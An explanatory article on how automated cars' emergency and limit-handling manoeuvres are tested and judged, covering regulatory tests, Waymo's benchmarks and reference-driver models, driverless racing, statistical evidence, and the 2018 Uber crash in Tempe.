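A remote stop lets someone outside the car end a run, but the stop itself needs testing too. Full braking during a drift takes away the grip the front tyres need for countersteer, so the car may spin. A spin may be acceptable in a wide, empty area, but near a wall or another car it could cause the crash the stop is meant to prevent.

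Engineers also raise the speed in steps. An increase of 10 per cent lengthens the stopping distance by 21 per cent, so they can check before each run that enough space remains. This works less well when the tyres saturate, because the car's behaviour changes and slower runs reveal little about it. Reaching saturation first at low speed on a slippery surface reduces the danger.

Stanford and Toyota combined several of these precautions in their tandem drifts. The Toyota Research Institute used a closed racetrack, Thunderhill in California, and fitted both cars with roll cages and fire suppression. Its engineers designed the leading car's controller for repeatable runs, which made that car's movements predictable for the chasing car. Wolverton reports in *Tandem Drifting on Autopilot* that each car also carried a driver, although software controlled the car, and that the teams completed about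 12 to 15 successful tests.

A driver in the car can take over, but not always in time. In the 20 m drift described earlier, an uncorrected error grows about twelvefold in a second. An expert already holding the wheel may correct it, but if that fails, the roll cage and the empty space have to protect the driver.

Chris Gerdes, who leads the Stanford work, says the track can change dramatically within minutes when the sun goes down. A speed that was safe in the afternoon may need checking again in the evening. Wolverton reports that both teams have since tried the drifting software on ice, but gives no measured results.

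### The sine-with-dwell test

Regulators have long tested cars at the limits of handling. To certify electronic stability control, US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 126 and international rules use a manoeuvre called sine with dwell, in which a steering robot imitates a driver who swerves one way and then back.

The test takes place on a dry, level surface with μ of about 0.9:

1. At 80 km/h, the robot slowly turns the steering wheel to find the angle A at which the car corners at 0.3 g.
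2. The car coasts at 80 km/h. The robot turns the wheel to one side and then to the other, following a sine wave of 0.7 cycles per second.
3. At the second peak, after 1.07 s, the robot holds the wheel still for half a second. This is the dwell, and it gives the rear of the car time to swing out. The robot then returns the wheel to the centre.
4. The first run uses a steering angle of 1.5A, and each later run adds 0.5A. The final angle is usually 270 degrees or 6.5A, whichever is larger, up to a maximum of 300 degrees. The robot then repeats the series with the first turn in the other direction.

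If A is 30 degrees, the angles run from 45 to 270 degrees in steps of 15, which makes 16 runs in each direction. The car has to pass all of them.

The car must stop rotating soon after the steering wheel returns to the centre. One second later, its yaw rate may be at most 35 per cent of the peak it reached after the steering reversed, and after 1.75 seconds it may be at most 20 per cent. If the peak was 40 degrees per second, the limits are 14 and 8 degrees per second.

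A car that barely responded to its steering would easily pass the stability requirement, so the standard also sets a minimum sideways movement. In runs at 5A or more, a vehicle weighing up to 3,500 kg when fully loaded must have moved at least 1.83 m sideways 1.07 s after the steering began. Developers of automated cars could apply both requirements, because a safety filter can also prevent spins by restricting the car so much that it can't avoid obstacles.

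Sine with dwell is a good example of a repeatable test, but it tells us only a limited amount about an automated car. The robot follows programmed steering angles wherever the car goes, so the test doesn't show whether the car can choose a path, stay in its lane or slow down in time. The test also uses a dry surface, so it doesn't cover ice, and the car starts out stable rather than in a skid.

### Targets that a car can hit

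To test whether a car avoids an obstacle, testers need an obstacle it can hit safely. The Global Vehicle Target imitates a car with soft panels on a low, motorised platform. In a collision, the panels come apart and the car drives over the platform. Pedestrian and cyclist dummies work similarly. Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* that these targets should look realistic to cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

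The motorised platforms limit what engineers can stage. The one that Schnelle and colleagues used could brake at up to 0.8 g, but they found that 0.5 g was the practical limit for repeatable runs that didn't damage its wheels. A real car can brake at about 0.9 g on dry asphalt. Soft targets also don't remove the main danger of a swerve, which is that the car could miss the target and then leave the track or roll over.

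### Waymo's track campaign

Schnelle and colleagues, all at Waymo, reported in 2023 how the company's automated car performed in such tests, apparently run in October 2021. They chose some of the hardest tests from Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for buyers, and from draft procedures by the US regulator NHTSA. The designers intended these tests for driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking.

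The car often slowed down before the emergency could develop. In one test, a child dummy runs out from behind two parked cars. Waymo's sensors detected the dummy before it went behind them, and the car slowed in advance. It also slowed for the parked cars themselves and for a junction on its map. The testers had to make several changes to create the intended emergencies:

- For the child, they added two more parked vehicles and blocked the view underneath them. They also removed the junction's side road and stop sign from the map and covered the signs on the track.
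- For a cyclist emerging from behind parked cars, they added a taller vehicle, because the sensors could see over and under the original ones.
- For a vehicle that changes lane to reveal a stationary car, they used a taller vehicle for the same reason.
- For a vehicle that cuts in and then brakes, they reduced the gap from 7.5 m to 6 m and then 3 m.

The car touched no target in any run, with or without these changes. The child and cyclist tests went up to 60 km/h and the tests with other vehicles up to 80 km/h.

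These results don't show how well the car handles at the limit. The 3 m gap tested its reactions, but a prompt response would have kept its tyres well below saturation. Suppose both vehicles were travelling at 40 km/h and the one in front braked at 0.5 g. If the car behind began to brake after 0.3 s, it would need about 0.51 g to avoid a collision, slightly more than half the grip on a dry road. Even after a delay of 0.7 s, full braking would be enough.

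Schnelle and colleagues counted any run without contact as a pass and don't report how close the car came to the targets each time. They also calculated that none of the tests with other vehicles had a high potential for severe injury, mainly because of the limits of the equipment and the track. They conclude that such tests can't be applied unchanged to automated cars, and they favour Waymo's programme of simulation and road driving. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, but the changes the researchers had to make to the tests are good evidence of the practical problem.

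Slowing down early is better than a skilful swerve, so a test shouldn't penalise it. But engineers still need to know what the car does when early detection fails. They can hide the target more thoroughly, as Waymo did, which tests the whole system from sensors to brakes. Or they can drive a real car on an empty track and insert a virtual obstacle into its software at a chosen time to collision. This tests the swerve without a target to hit, but it doesn't test perception. A fair evaluation needs both kinds of test, because a car might detect a child in time and then choose a manoeuvre that its tyres can't perform.

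Schnelle and colleagues warn that a map made specially for a test could make the result unrepresentative, even if nobody intends to cheat. An independent tester would therefore need to control the map or at least check any changes to it.

The protocols have changed since Waymo's tests, which used versions from 2019 to 2021. Euro NCAP has added motorcyclists to its emergency-braking tests, and in 2026 it reorganised its ratings around safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash. It still rates cars with human drivers, so a good rating would not show that a car can drive itself safely.

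### Racing with nobody aboard

Driverless racing lets engineers test cars at speeds where a crash could kill a driver. In the two main series, the US-based Indy Autonomous Challenge and the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL), teams receive identical cars and write the software. According to Sports Illustrated's *A2RL*, the Abu Dhabi series removes crash structures and the halo, the bar that protects a driver's head.

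People can still be in the pits or beside the track. At Italy's Imola circuit in September 2026, the driverless cars shared a pit lane with cars driven by humans, according to the Motorsport.com article *A2RL’s first international race brings autonomous thrills to legendary circuit*. Organisers therefore still need barriers and must control who enters the track.

The cars have progressed from driving alone to racing one another. In January 2025, the Indy Autonomous Challenge held a 20-lap race between four cars on an oval in Las Vegas, which it called the first multi-car autonomous race to be completed successfully. That July, eight teams competed, running one car at a time, at Laguna Seca in California, where bends and steep drops make the track harder to drive than an oval.

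Caltech, whose car took part, describes the rules for that event. A team started its car by pressing a button, and the car then had up to 12 minutes to set its fastest lap. The team could send only simple commands to adjust settings, for at most 10 seconds on the last straight of each lap, so nobody could rescue a sliding car by remote control.

Caltech's car had set the fastest first and second laps of the competition so far when a wheel locked on the third lap, and the car spun and hit a wall. Officials stopped the session with a red flag, and under the rules the team lost its two fastest laps. This penalty gives teams a reason to leave some margin, but it can only affect the choices they make before a run.

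A2RL moved on to larger groups, with six cars racing together in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. Five cars entered its race at Imola the following September. The teams practised on a digital version of the circuit, then tested on the real one for ten days. During the race, they could watch their cars but not communicate with them. Only two cars finished. One had dropped out with a brake problem before the start, and two others collided.

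The collision began when a sensor failure left the leading car, from the Italian team Unimore, unable to detect its surroundings. Its software stopped it quickly as a safety measure, and the PoliMOVE car behind hit it. *UAE’s Kinetiz wins A2RL’s first international autonomous car race in Italy* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM, puts the PoliMOVE car within a second of the leader from the start.

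If two cars can brake equally hard, one following a second behind has about a second to begin braking. So either the gap had become much shorter or the following car braked too late or too weakly. The crash also shows that a stop that is safe on an empty track can be dangerous on a motorway, so engineers have to test emergency stops with other vehicles behind.

The Indy Autonomous Challenge held its first passing competition on a road course at Laguna Seca, two days before the scheduled race at Imola. Purdue University's *Purdue AI Racing team sets track record at Laguna Seca* reports no accidents and a record lap of 1 minute 27.731 seconds, an average of about 148 km/h. The team had practised at the circuit for three weeks, and a qualifying round in simulation had exposed many software bugs that the team could fix before the race. Unimore won the passing competition after overtaking three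 times in the Corkscrew, a steep downhill sequence of bends, according to TecnoAndroid's *Unimore vince l’Indy Autonomous Challenge a Laguna Seca*.

One race without an accident is limited evidence of reliability. Johannes Betz, whose team at the Technical University of Munich won the A2RL title in 2024 and 2025, showed a side-by-side overtake at a robotics conference in June 2026. According to Leiphone's *慕尼黑工大Johannes Betz 教授：时速300公里的自动驾驶超车*, he said the manoeuvre succeeds nine times out of ten and the tenth attempt would probably end in a crash. At that rate, if each attempt is independent, a car has about a 35 per cent chance of completing ten overtakes without a crash.

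Betz's team chose separate programs for perception, planning and control instead of reinforcement learning, because at 300 km/h any mistake could destroy a million-dollar car. The team also leaves some of the track's width unused in case the car understeers or oversteers, so even a successful racing team keeps a margin below the theoretical limit.

### How far racing transfers to roads

Organisers present racing as preparation for ordinary traffic. In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi takes driverless racing to Italy* (2026), Alessandro Tucci of Aspire, which runs A2RL, argues that racing several cars together resembles city driving, where an automated car must share the road with other cars, cyclists and pedestrians. He also says two leading teams set their fastest laps on tyres that had already run 800 km, whereas a human driver wears out a set in about 150 km.

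Of what is learned in racing, the control methods have the best chance of transferring to road cars. Racing tests whether a car can estimate its grip as the tyres wear, plan a path close to the limit of that grip and keep driving when a sensor fails. At Laguna Seca, for example, the cars briefly lost satellite positioning under pedestrian bridges and had to predict their own motion.

Tucci's comparison of the racetrack with a city is much weaker. All the cars on a racetrack travel in the same direction, and no children run out from behind parked vans. The teams know the circuit and practise on it for days, while a road car may reach its first icy bend without warning. Racing cars also have special tyres and low bodies, so engineers would have to replace even an accurate tyre model before the software could control a family car.

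The sudden stop at Imola resembled a road emergency more than a planned fast lap does, and the following car failed to avoid the obstacle. But one crash can't establish how racing software would perform on roads.

The Indy Autonomous Challenge set up a company, Aidoptation, in February 2025 to bring its technology to motorways. Engineers could run a useful test of whether the racing software works in an ordinary car by driving one on an unfamiliar, slippery closed course, with soft targets that appear without warning. They could then compare the results with those from the same car using conventional stability control and emergency braking.

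## How is an evasive manoeuvre judged good enough to release?

Developers can't wait for real emergencies to show whether a car's evasive manoeuvres are reliable. Suppose a car needs to brake or swerve at the limit once in 200,000 km. A test fleet would have to drive 60 million km to meet 300 such emergencies, and any change to the software could make the results out of date.

Even 300 successes would prove less than they seem to. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

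p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 emergencies without a failure, the bound is 1 per cent, so the car might still crash in up to one emergency in 100. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 emergencies without a failure, or 6 billion km at the assumed rate. A single failure in n emergencies raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Developers stage or simulate emergencies and compare the car's response in each one with a standard, often a reference driver model, which simulates an attentive and competent human driver.

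### Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo judged whether its cars' evasive manoeuvres were good enough before it offered rides without a human driver in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The method covers conflicts that another road user starts, for instance by running a red light, and assumes that the car's hardware is working.

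Waymo's engineers began by listing the combinations of road layout, road users and movements that could lead to a conflict. They checked the list against crash databases, recordings of human crashes and near-crashes, and their own test driving. Before expanding from suburban Chandler, Arizona, they looked for what would be different in a dense city. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco, so they added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. They also added one in which a person jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

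For most scenarios, engineers staged a conflict on a closed course, using drivers or dummies, and recorded it with an instrumented car's sensors. They could then make the conflict more urgent by changing the positions or speeds of the other road users in the recording, which let them test new software on a near-crash without staging one. They preferred real sensor data because errors in perception affect how soon a car reacts. When a scenario was too dangerous or impractical to stage, they simulated the sensor data as well.

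The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, which the engineers defined by the type of conflict and the other road user. To pass, Waymo's system had to do at least as well as the reference driver in every group, and also across all the scenarios with vehicles and across all those with pedestrians and cyclists. The engineers counted both collisions and likely serious injuries. For a crash between vehicles, a predicted 5 per cent chance of serious injury was enough to count. The threshold was 1.5 per cent for a child on foot and 10 per cent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

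Waymo's system passed. The grouping prevents a good record with cars from hiding a poor one with cyclists. Within a group, though, a crash that only Waymo's system avoids can offset one that only the reference driver avoids.

Kusano and colleagues also did not estimate the risk of a second collision, which matters especially for swerves because a car that moves into the next lane may be in the way of another vehicle. The roads they covered had speed limits of at most 48 km/h. By the earlier formulas, braking is usually better than swerving at that speed on a dry road, so their result is little evidence about swerving at the limits of handling.

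### NIEON, a driver who never looks away

Waymo called its reference driver NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. NIEON reacts after a delay based on recordings of human drivers who were watching the road. The delay is shorter when the danger develops suddenly, as when a car ahead brakes hard, than when it develops gradually. Waymo can make the standard stricter by subtracting a fixed amount from every delay, and it holds its system to a stricter standard with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles.

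The simulator tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right for NIEON, and counts only the best outcome. A real attentive driver has to choose one without knowing how each will turn out, so NIEON is harder to beat than such a driver would be.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026; first released by Waymo in 2022) tested NIEON and Waymo's system in reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler over ten years. The researchers placed one or the other in the car that had to respond to someone else's mistake, and excluded crashes in which that car was hit from behind. Sixteen of the simulations led to a conflict.

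| | NIEON | Waymo's system |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented, of 16 | 10 (62.5%) | 12 (75%) |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 84% | 93% |

Waymo's system prevented only two more crashes than NIEON. If it prevented the same ten as NIEON plus those two, the evidence that it is better at avoiding crashes is as strong as the evidence that a coin is biased after two tosses that both land heads. The difference in injury risk looks larger, because Waymo's system left less than half as much risk as NIEON did. Scanlon and colleagues add that the system reduced the risk further than NIEON in every event. But NIEON had already prevented ten of the crashes, so the system can have improved on it in at most six.

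Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* says the study was meant to examine a method, not to set exact specifications. It also says that Waymo's system prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable fatal crashes without an urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. Those cases are not among the 16.

### What happens before the emergency

Scanlon and colleagues explain that NIEON starts each conflict at the same speed and position as the system under test. It therefore cannot slow down before the conflict begins. Matching these conditions isolates the quality of the evasive manoeuvre, but it also means that a system that approaches a hazard too fast is compared with a human who approached it just as fast.

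A change in ordinary driving can therefore shift the benchmark. In one release that Kusano and colleagues examined, the software braked earlier and harder for pedestrians in one group of scenarios instead of passing close to them. Simulated collisions rose, but the comparison with NIEON hardly changed because NIEON also started from a different position. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it.

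The same limitation matters in a real crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had stepped into the road from behind an SUV during morning drop-off at a school. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before contact. The company says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 23 km/h. An impact at 10 km/h has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 23 km/h, so the braking made a large difference if the model is right.

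KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the child walked to the pavement afterwards. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) says federal investigators will focus on whether the car exercised appropriate caution. This is a different question from the one Waymo used its model to address. The McGraw Hill piece also mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked cars nearby.

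A slightly lower approach speed could have changed the outcome. By the earlier formula for stopping distance, the braking that slowed the car from 27 to 10 km/h would have brought it to a stop from about 25 or 26 km/h. This figure is rough because Waymo gives only approximate speeds. Even so, a benchmark that begins when the child appears can miss how much the approach speed matters.

### ReD, the 2026 successor

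In 2026, Waymo introduced a new reference driver model, ReD, which it says it uses to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, whereas ReD also selects a manoeuvre and can switch to a different one. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind ReD, a collaboration between Waymo and Delft University of Technology.

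Active inference is a theory from neuroscience. It holds that living things act so as to bring about the observations that they expect and prefer. A driver expects to stay in lane and not to collide, so an oncoming car in that lane is a surprise in the theory's technical sense. Every fifth of a second, the simulated driver goes through these steps:

1. It estimates the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead from how large the vehicle looks and how fast it appears to grow. It can't detect growth below a certain rate, so it may be slow to notice that a distant car is braking.
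2. It imagines 75 possible futures for the other vehicle. At first these mostly follow the rules of the road. Once the other driver breaks a rule, the model stops relying on the rules to predict what that driver will do.
3. It calculates how much worse its present plan is than the best outcome it could hope for. This shortfall, ε, is the surprise. The model adds it to a running total, E(new) = E(old) + λε, where λ sets how quickly the total grows.
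4. While the total is below 1, the driver continues with its plan. When the total reaches 1, the driver looks for a new one. It tries 100 combinations of steering, braking and acceleration, then searches near the ten best, and repeats this for ten rounds in all.

The model chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy,

G = −Σ (pragmatic value + epistemic value),

where the sum runs over the next six seconds. Pragmatic value measures how well the predicted outcome fits the driver's preferences. These are to keep up speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh control, keep a safe distance and avoid a collision, or at least make it less severe. Epistemic value measures how much the driver would learn. Removing it made almost no difference in the collision tests, so the choice there was essentially a trade-off between the preferences.

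In one simulation, the driver was following a car at 54 km/h when that car braked. The driver took 0.6 s to notice, another 0.6 s to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 s to move a foot to the brake, for a total response time of 1.4 s. At higher speeds or shorter distances, the simulated driver tended to swerve as well as brake.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data in three situations. In the first, a car ahead brakes. In 896 simulations, the model's response times grew with the distance between the cars, much as they do in published human studies. In the second, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. Volunteers in a driving simulator in Leeds usually escaped when the car crossed at a steep or shallow angle, but most collided when the angle was in between and neither side offered a clear way out. The model reproduced this pattern, colliding in 82 per cent of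 the intermediate cases. Schumann and colleagues had adjusted the model by hand to fit these first two situations.

The third situation is the strongest test, because the researchers didn't adjust the model for it. The data came from 52 people in a Canadian simulator, where a car turned right into the driver's path at a junction. Both the humans and the model usually avoided the car if it had first stopped, and often hit it if it hadn't. The median reaction times of the humans and the model generally differed by no more than 0.2 s.

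The model was less accurate in some respects. Its reaction times varied less than real people's, and when the oncoming car crossed at a shallow angle, it typically steered at least half a second too late. It also assumes that the other driver won't react. None of the three tests varied the road's grip, so they don't show how an attentive driver would respond on ice.

A realistic driver model can also be an undemanding standard. The model collided in 82 per cent of the intermediate cases, so a system that collided in 80 per cent would do slightly better. When the researchers let the model evaluate ten times as many plans, its collision rate in those cases fell to 52 per cent. An automated car may have far more computing power than this model of human planning allows for, so it can reasonably be expected to do better than a person in these cases.

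Waymo says ReD can also represent how a competent driver anticipates danger and avoids entering a conflict. That would address NIEON's main limitation, but the three comparisons with human data cover only what drivers do once a conflict has begun.

### A developer that writes its own benchmark

Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote the papers on NIEON, ReD and Collision Avoidance Testing. The company also runs the simulator, chooses the scenarios and decides how fast its reference driver reacts. It has an interest in a standard that its cars can meet, even if every researcher is careful.

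As evidence of its openness, Waymo cites the publication of the model behind ReD in *Nature Communications* and its release of the research code under a non-commercial licence. It also says it is working with researchers, regulators and standards organisations such as SAE to agree on how to use reference drivers.

Outsiders can check the published driver model by running its code and comparing it with new human data. They can't repeat the release decision, though, because it also depends on Waymo's driving software, its scenarios and its settings for the reference driver. An independent body could provide much of the missing check by choosing the settings and keeping some of the scenarios secret until the test.

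A regulator can also define the standard. A proposed United Nations regulation requires that an automated system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes ways to use data to determine which scenarios are foreseeable, and uses simulations to estimate how often a skilled and attentive driver would fail to avoid a collision. That estimate depends on the driver model, and the paper leaves it to future work to determine whether its model is appropriate.

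### Testing outside the training conditions

A learned manoeuvre that beats a reference driver in familiar scenarios may still fail in unfamiliar ones. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tested this with a J-turn controller developed by the ManeuverGPT method described earlier. The controller's reported success rate of 90 per cent came from trials that were all on dry asphalt and from the same starting state.

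The researchers argue that a test should vary physical conditions that stayed fixed in training and apply a requirement that the training score left out. Training had scored the car's final direction, collisions and jerkiness, so a car could score well while still sliding. In the new test, the car had to turn to within 10 degrees of 180 before the controller handed over. For the last half-second, it had to keep its rotation below 20 degrees per second and its sideslip below 15 degrees.

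They ran 1,152 simulations, covering every combination of four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the start, four reversing speeds, three angles at which the controller began to countersteer, day or night, and three durations of driving afterwards. The car completed the turn in 215 runs and met both requirements in 195, or 16.9 per cent of the total. It turned too little in 666 runs and too far in 271.

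Switching from the old score to the new one also changed which settings counted as safe. Reversing at 18 m/s with a late switch to countersteer came out best on the simulator's built-in score, which allowed an error of 25 degrees and included the driving after the handover. Every run with that combination failed the new test. The car typically stopped turning at 158 degrees and drifted round the rest of the way after the controller had finished.

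The controller copes better with new roads than the fall from 90 to 17 per cent suggests. No run succeeded when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator had placed the car on the road, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. A real car would not start a manoeuvre in that state. The researchers also changed the controller's switching points, which a developer would normally leave at their best values. The table shows these effects separately.

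| Runs included | Accepted |
|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 16.9% |
| All except those with the half-second wait | 22.6% |
| Best combination of switching points | 56% |
| Best combination, without the half-second wait | 75% |

Even the most favourable figure is below the reported 90 per cent. Low friction doesn't clearly explain the shortfall, since the car succeeded slightly more often in rain than in clear weather. It did worst in fog, but the simulated car was already rolling at the start of those runs, so the fog may not have mattered.

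The team then had an instrumented Mini perform two J-turns in an open car park, at a low speed where the simulations predicted the turn could succeed. The car turned 179 and 171 degrees and remained stable in both runs. The comparison also exposed a serious fault in the simulator, whose car had reached sideways accelerations of about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. The simulator was therefore useful for predicting how far the car would turn, but not the forces on it.

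### What the safety standards ask

Three international standards shape how manufacturers argue that such a system is safe, but none was written mainly for a learned controller driving at the limits of handling.

ISO 26262 requires developers to identify and control the dangers that faulty hardware or software could cause, such as a steering motor failing during a swerve. But, as Chandra Shekar and colleagues point out, nothing has malfunctioned when a policy spins the car on a surface it was never trained on.

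ISO 21448 covers this second problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers following it look for conditions in which a system without faults performs badly, and try to reduce the number of unknown dangerous situations. This approach suits a learned controller better, but the dangerous conditions are hard to list because they interact. In the J-turn tests, switching to countersteer later helped at a reversing speed of 10 m/s but prevented the turn at 6 m/s, an interaction that testing speed and switching point separately would not have revealed.

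ISO 34502 describes how to test automated driving with scenarios. It lets developers set a limit on how often the system behaves dangerously, or require it to prevent any crash that a competent and careful driver would prevent. Waymo's method draws on both approaches. Comparison with a careful driver works for braking and simple swerves, but few careful drivers can perform a J-turn or hold a drift, so a car could outperform them even if it failed half the time. For these manoeuvres, a more useful standard is the best conventional response the same car could make, such as full braking.

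### Why simulated successes count for less

Simulation can provide enough trials to give a low upper bound on the failure rate, but the trials seldom meet any of the assumptions behind that bound. If a car passed 13,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about one failure in 4,300. The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they are a random sample of the emergencies the car will meet, and that a success in the test would also be a success on the road.

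Many simulated trials are nearly copies of one another. In the J-turn experiment, neither the time of day nor the driving afterwards affected the manoeuvre, so the 1,152 runs amounted to 192 different conditions repeated six times. If every run had succeeded, the 3/n upper bound on the failure rate would have been 0.3 per cent with n = 1,152, but 1.6 per cent with n = 192. Repeating a whole test adds even less information. When Waymo ran its evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision scores for its groups rarely changed by more than 1.5 per cent.

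The scenarios aren't a random sample either. Kusano and colleagues deliberately avoided adding many that were too easy or impossible for NIEON, because those don't help compare NIEON with Waymo's system. They also didn't weight the scenarios by how often each occurs in traffic, and they say the method isn't meant to estimate a crash rate. When they reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on new road tests, 106 (25 per cent) were of kinds the existing set didn't cover.

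Engineers also use the same scenarios to check changes during development. If they fix each failure and rerun the test, the car will eventually pass, but it may have improved only on those cases. Scenarios that the developers have never seen therefore give better evidence.

Running more simulations cannot correct an error in the simulator. Suppose that in 1 per cent of emergencies the simulated car escapes but the real one would crash. The real failure rate is then at least 1 per cent, however many simulations the car passes. Real tests can measure such errors, but only slowly. For each launch, Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on a track and checked that the simulator had predicted at least as many collisions as occurred there. Even if the simulator had missed no collisions in all 70, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the rate of such misses at about 4 per cent. These runs used soft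 pedestrian and cyclist dummies, so they are even weaker evidence about a high-speed swerve around a lorry. The J-turn succeeded in both of its real runs, for which the exact formula gives an upper bound of 78 per cent on the failure rate.

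## May a car experiment on public roads?

Even a well-tested car eventually has to drive among people who never agreed to take part in its development. Developers can learn from that driving in three ways:

- **Road testing.** The car drives with fixed software while a trained person, the safety driver, sits ready to take over. At each moment it does what the software rates as best.
- **Learning from logs.** The car records its driving, and engineers use the recordings later to improve the software.
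- **Deliberate experiment.** The car takes an action that its software rates as riskier than another, because the result will be informative.

Suppose a car's software would normally take a wet bend at 50 km/h. In a road test, the car takes the bend at that speed, and engineers can study the log afterwards. In a deliberate experiment, it might take the bend at 60 km/h to find out whether the tyres hold.

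The boundary between a road test and a deliberate experiment is not perfectly sharp, because nobody knows exactly how new software will behave in traffic, and a company puts it on the road partly to find out. A badly prepared road test can be as dangerous to a pedestrian as an experiment. But the company can reduce the risk of a road test as far as possible without defeating its purpose, whereas a deliberate experiment needs some of the risk to work.

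In 2020 Waymo described how it replayed logs, drove on public roads with trained operators, and simulated what the car would have done if an operator had not taken over. By that September its cars had driven over 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of them without a human driver. Uber's self-driving division also combined road testing with logs, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's cars followed mapped routes, operators flagged unusual events on a tablet, and engineers reviewed the video.

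Neither account describes a car choosing a riskier action in traffic to learn from it. The two companies' practices show that road development doesn't require such experiments, but they are several years old and may not reflect what the whole industry does now.

### The crash in Tempe

Road testing can kill people even when the car isn't deliberately experimenting. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and had street lighting.

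The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Time before impact | Speed | Classification and predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Unknown object, stationary |
| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle, stationary |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 72 km/h | Alternately vehicle and unknown object, either stationary or moving along the next lane |
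| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle, stationary |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Bicycle, in the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her steady walk across the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to expect people to cross away from a marked crossing.

At 1.5 seconds before impact the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Uber had programmed the software to suppress braking for one second if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real. The operator could take over, but the car did not alert her. Uber told investigators that it wanted to prevent false alarms from causing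 violent manoeuvres.

Once that second had passed, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before the impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at about 63 km/h.

The software suppressed braking for roughly 19 of the car's last 22 metres before impact. Police tests found that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 70 km/h in 21 m. If the brakes had taken 0.2 s to respond, full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 23 km/h. Braking alone could therefore have avoided most of the harm, without a drift or a skilled swerve.

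Removing only the one-second delay would have helped much less, because Uber's limit on how quickly braking force could build up would still have applied. The car would have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h.

The Volvo's own emergency braking was also off. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors in these simulations, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also tested a standard XC90 by recreating the crash with a dummy on a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

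### Relying on a person to intervene

Uber's main protection against software failures was the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone, and she looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond in time.

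The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew of each car from two operators to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. People are bad at watching for rare failures, so a safety driver tends to become less vigilant as the software improves. Suppose the software makes one dangerous mistake every 100,000 km, and an operator who is watching the road catches 99 per cent of them. If the operator always watches, the car crashes once every 10 million km. If the operator looks away 34 per cent of the time and catches no mistakes while doing so, it crashes about once every 290,000 km.

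A safety driver is even less dependable when a car is sliding, because errors grow quickly. A developer who wants a car to slide therefore also needs a safety filter and empty space.

Uber resumed road testing in December 2018 with two operators per car and a camera that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. It had moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also removed the one-second suppression, and reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. This suggests the suppression was unnecessary, though Uber had also improved its detection software.

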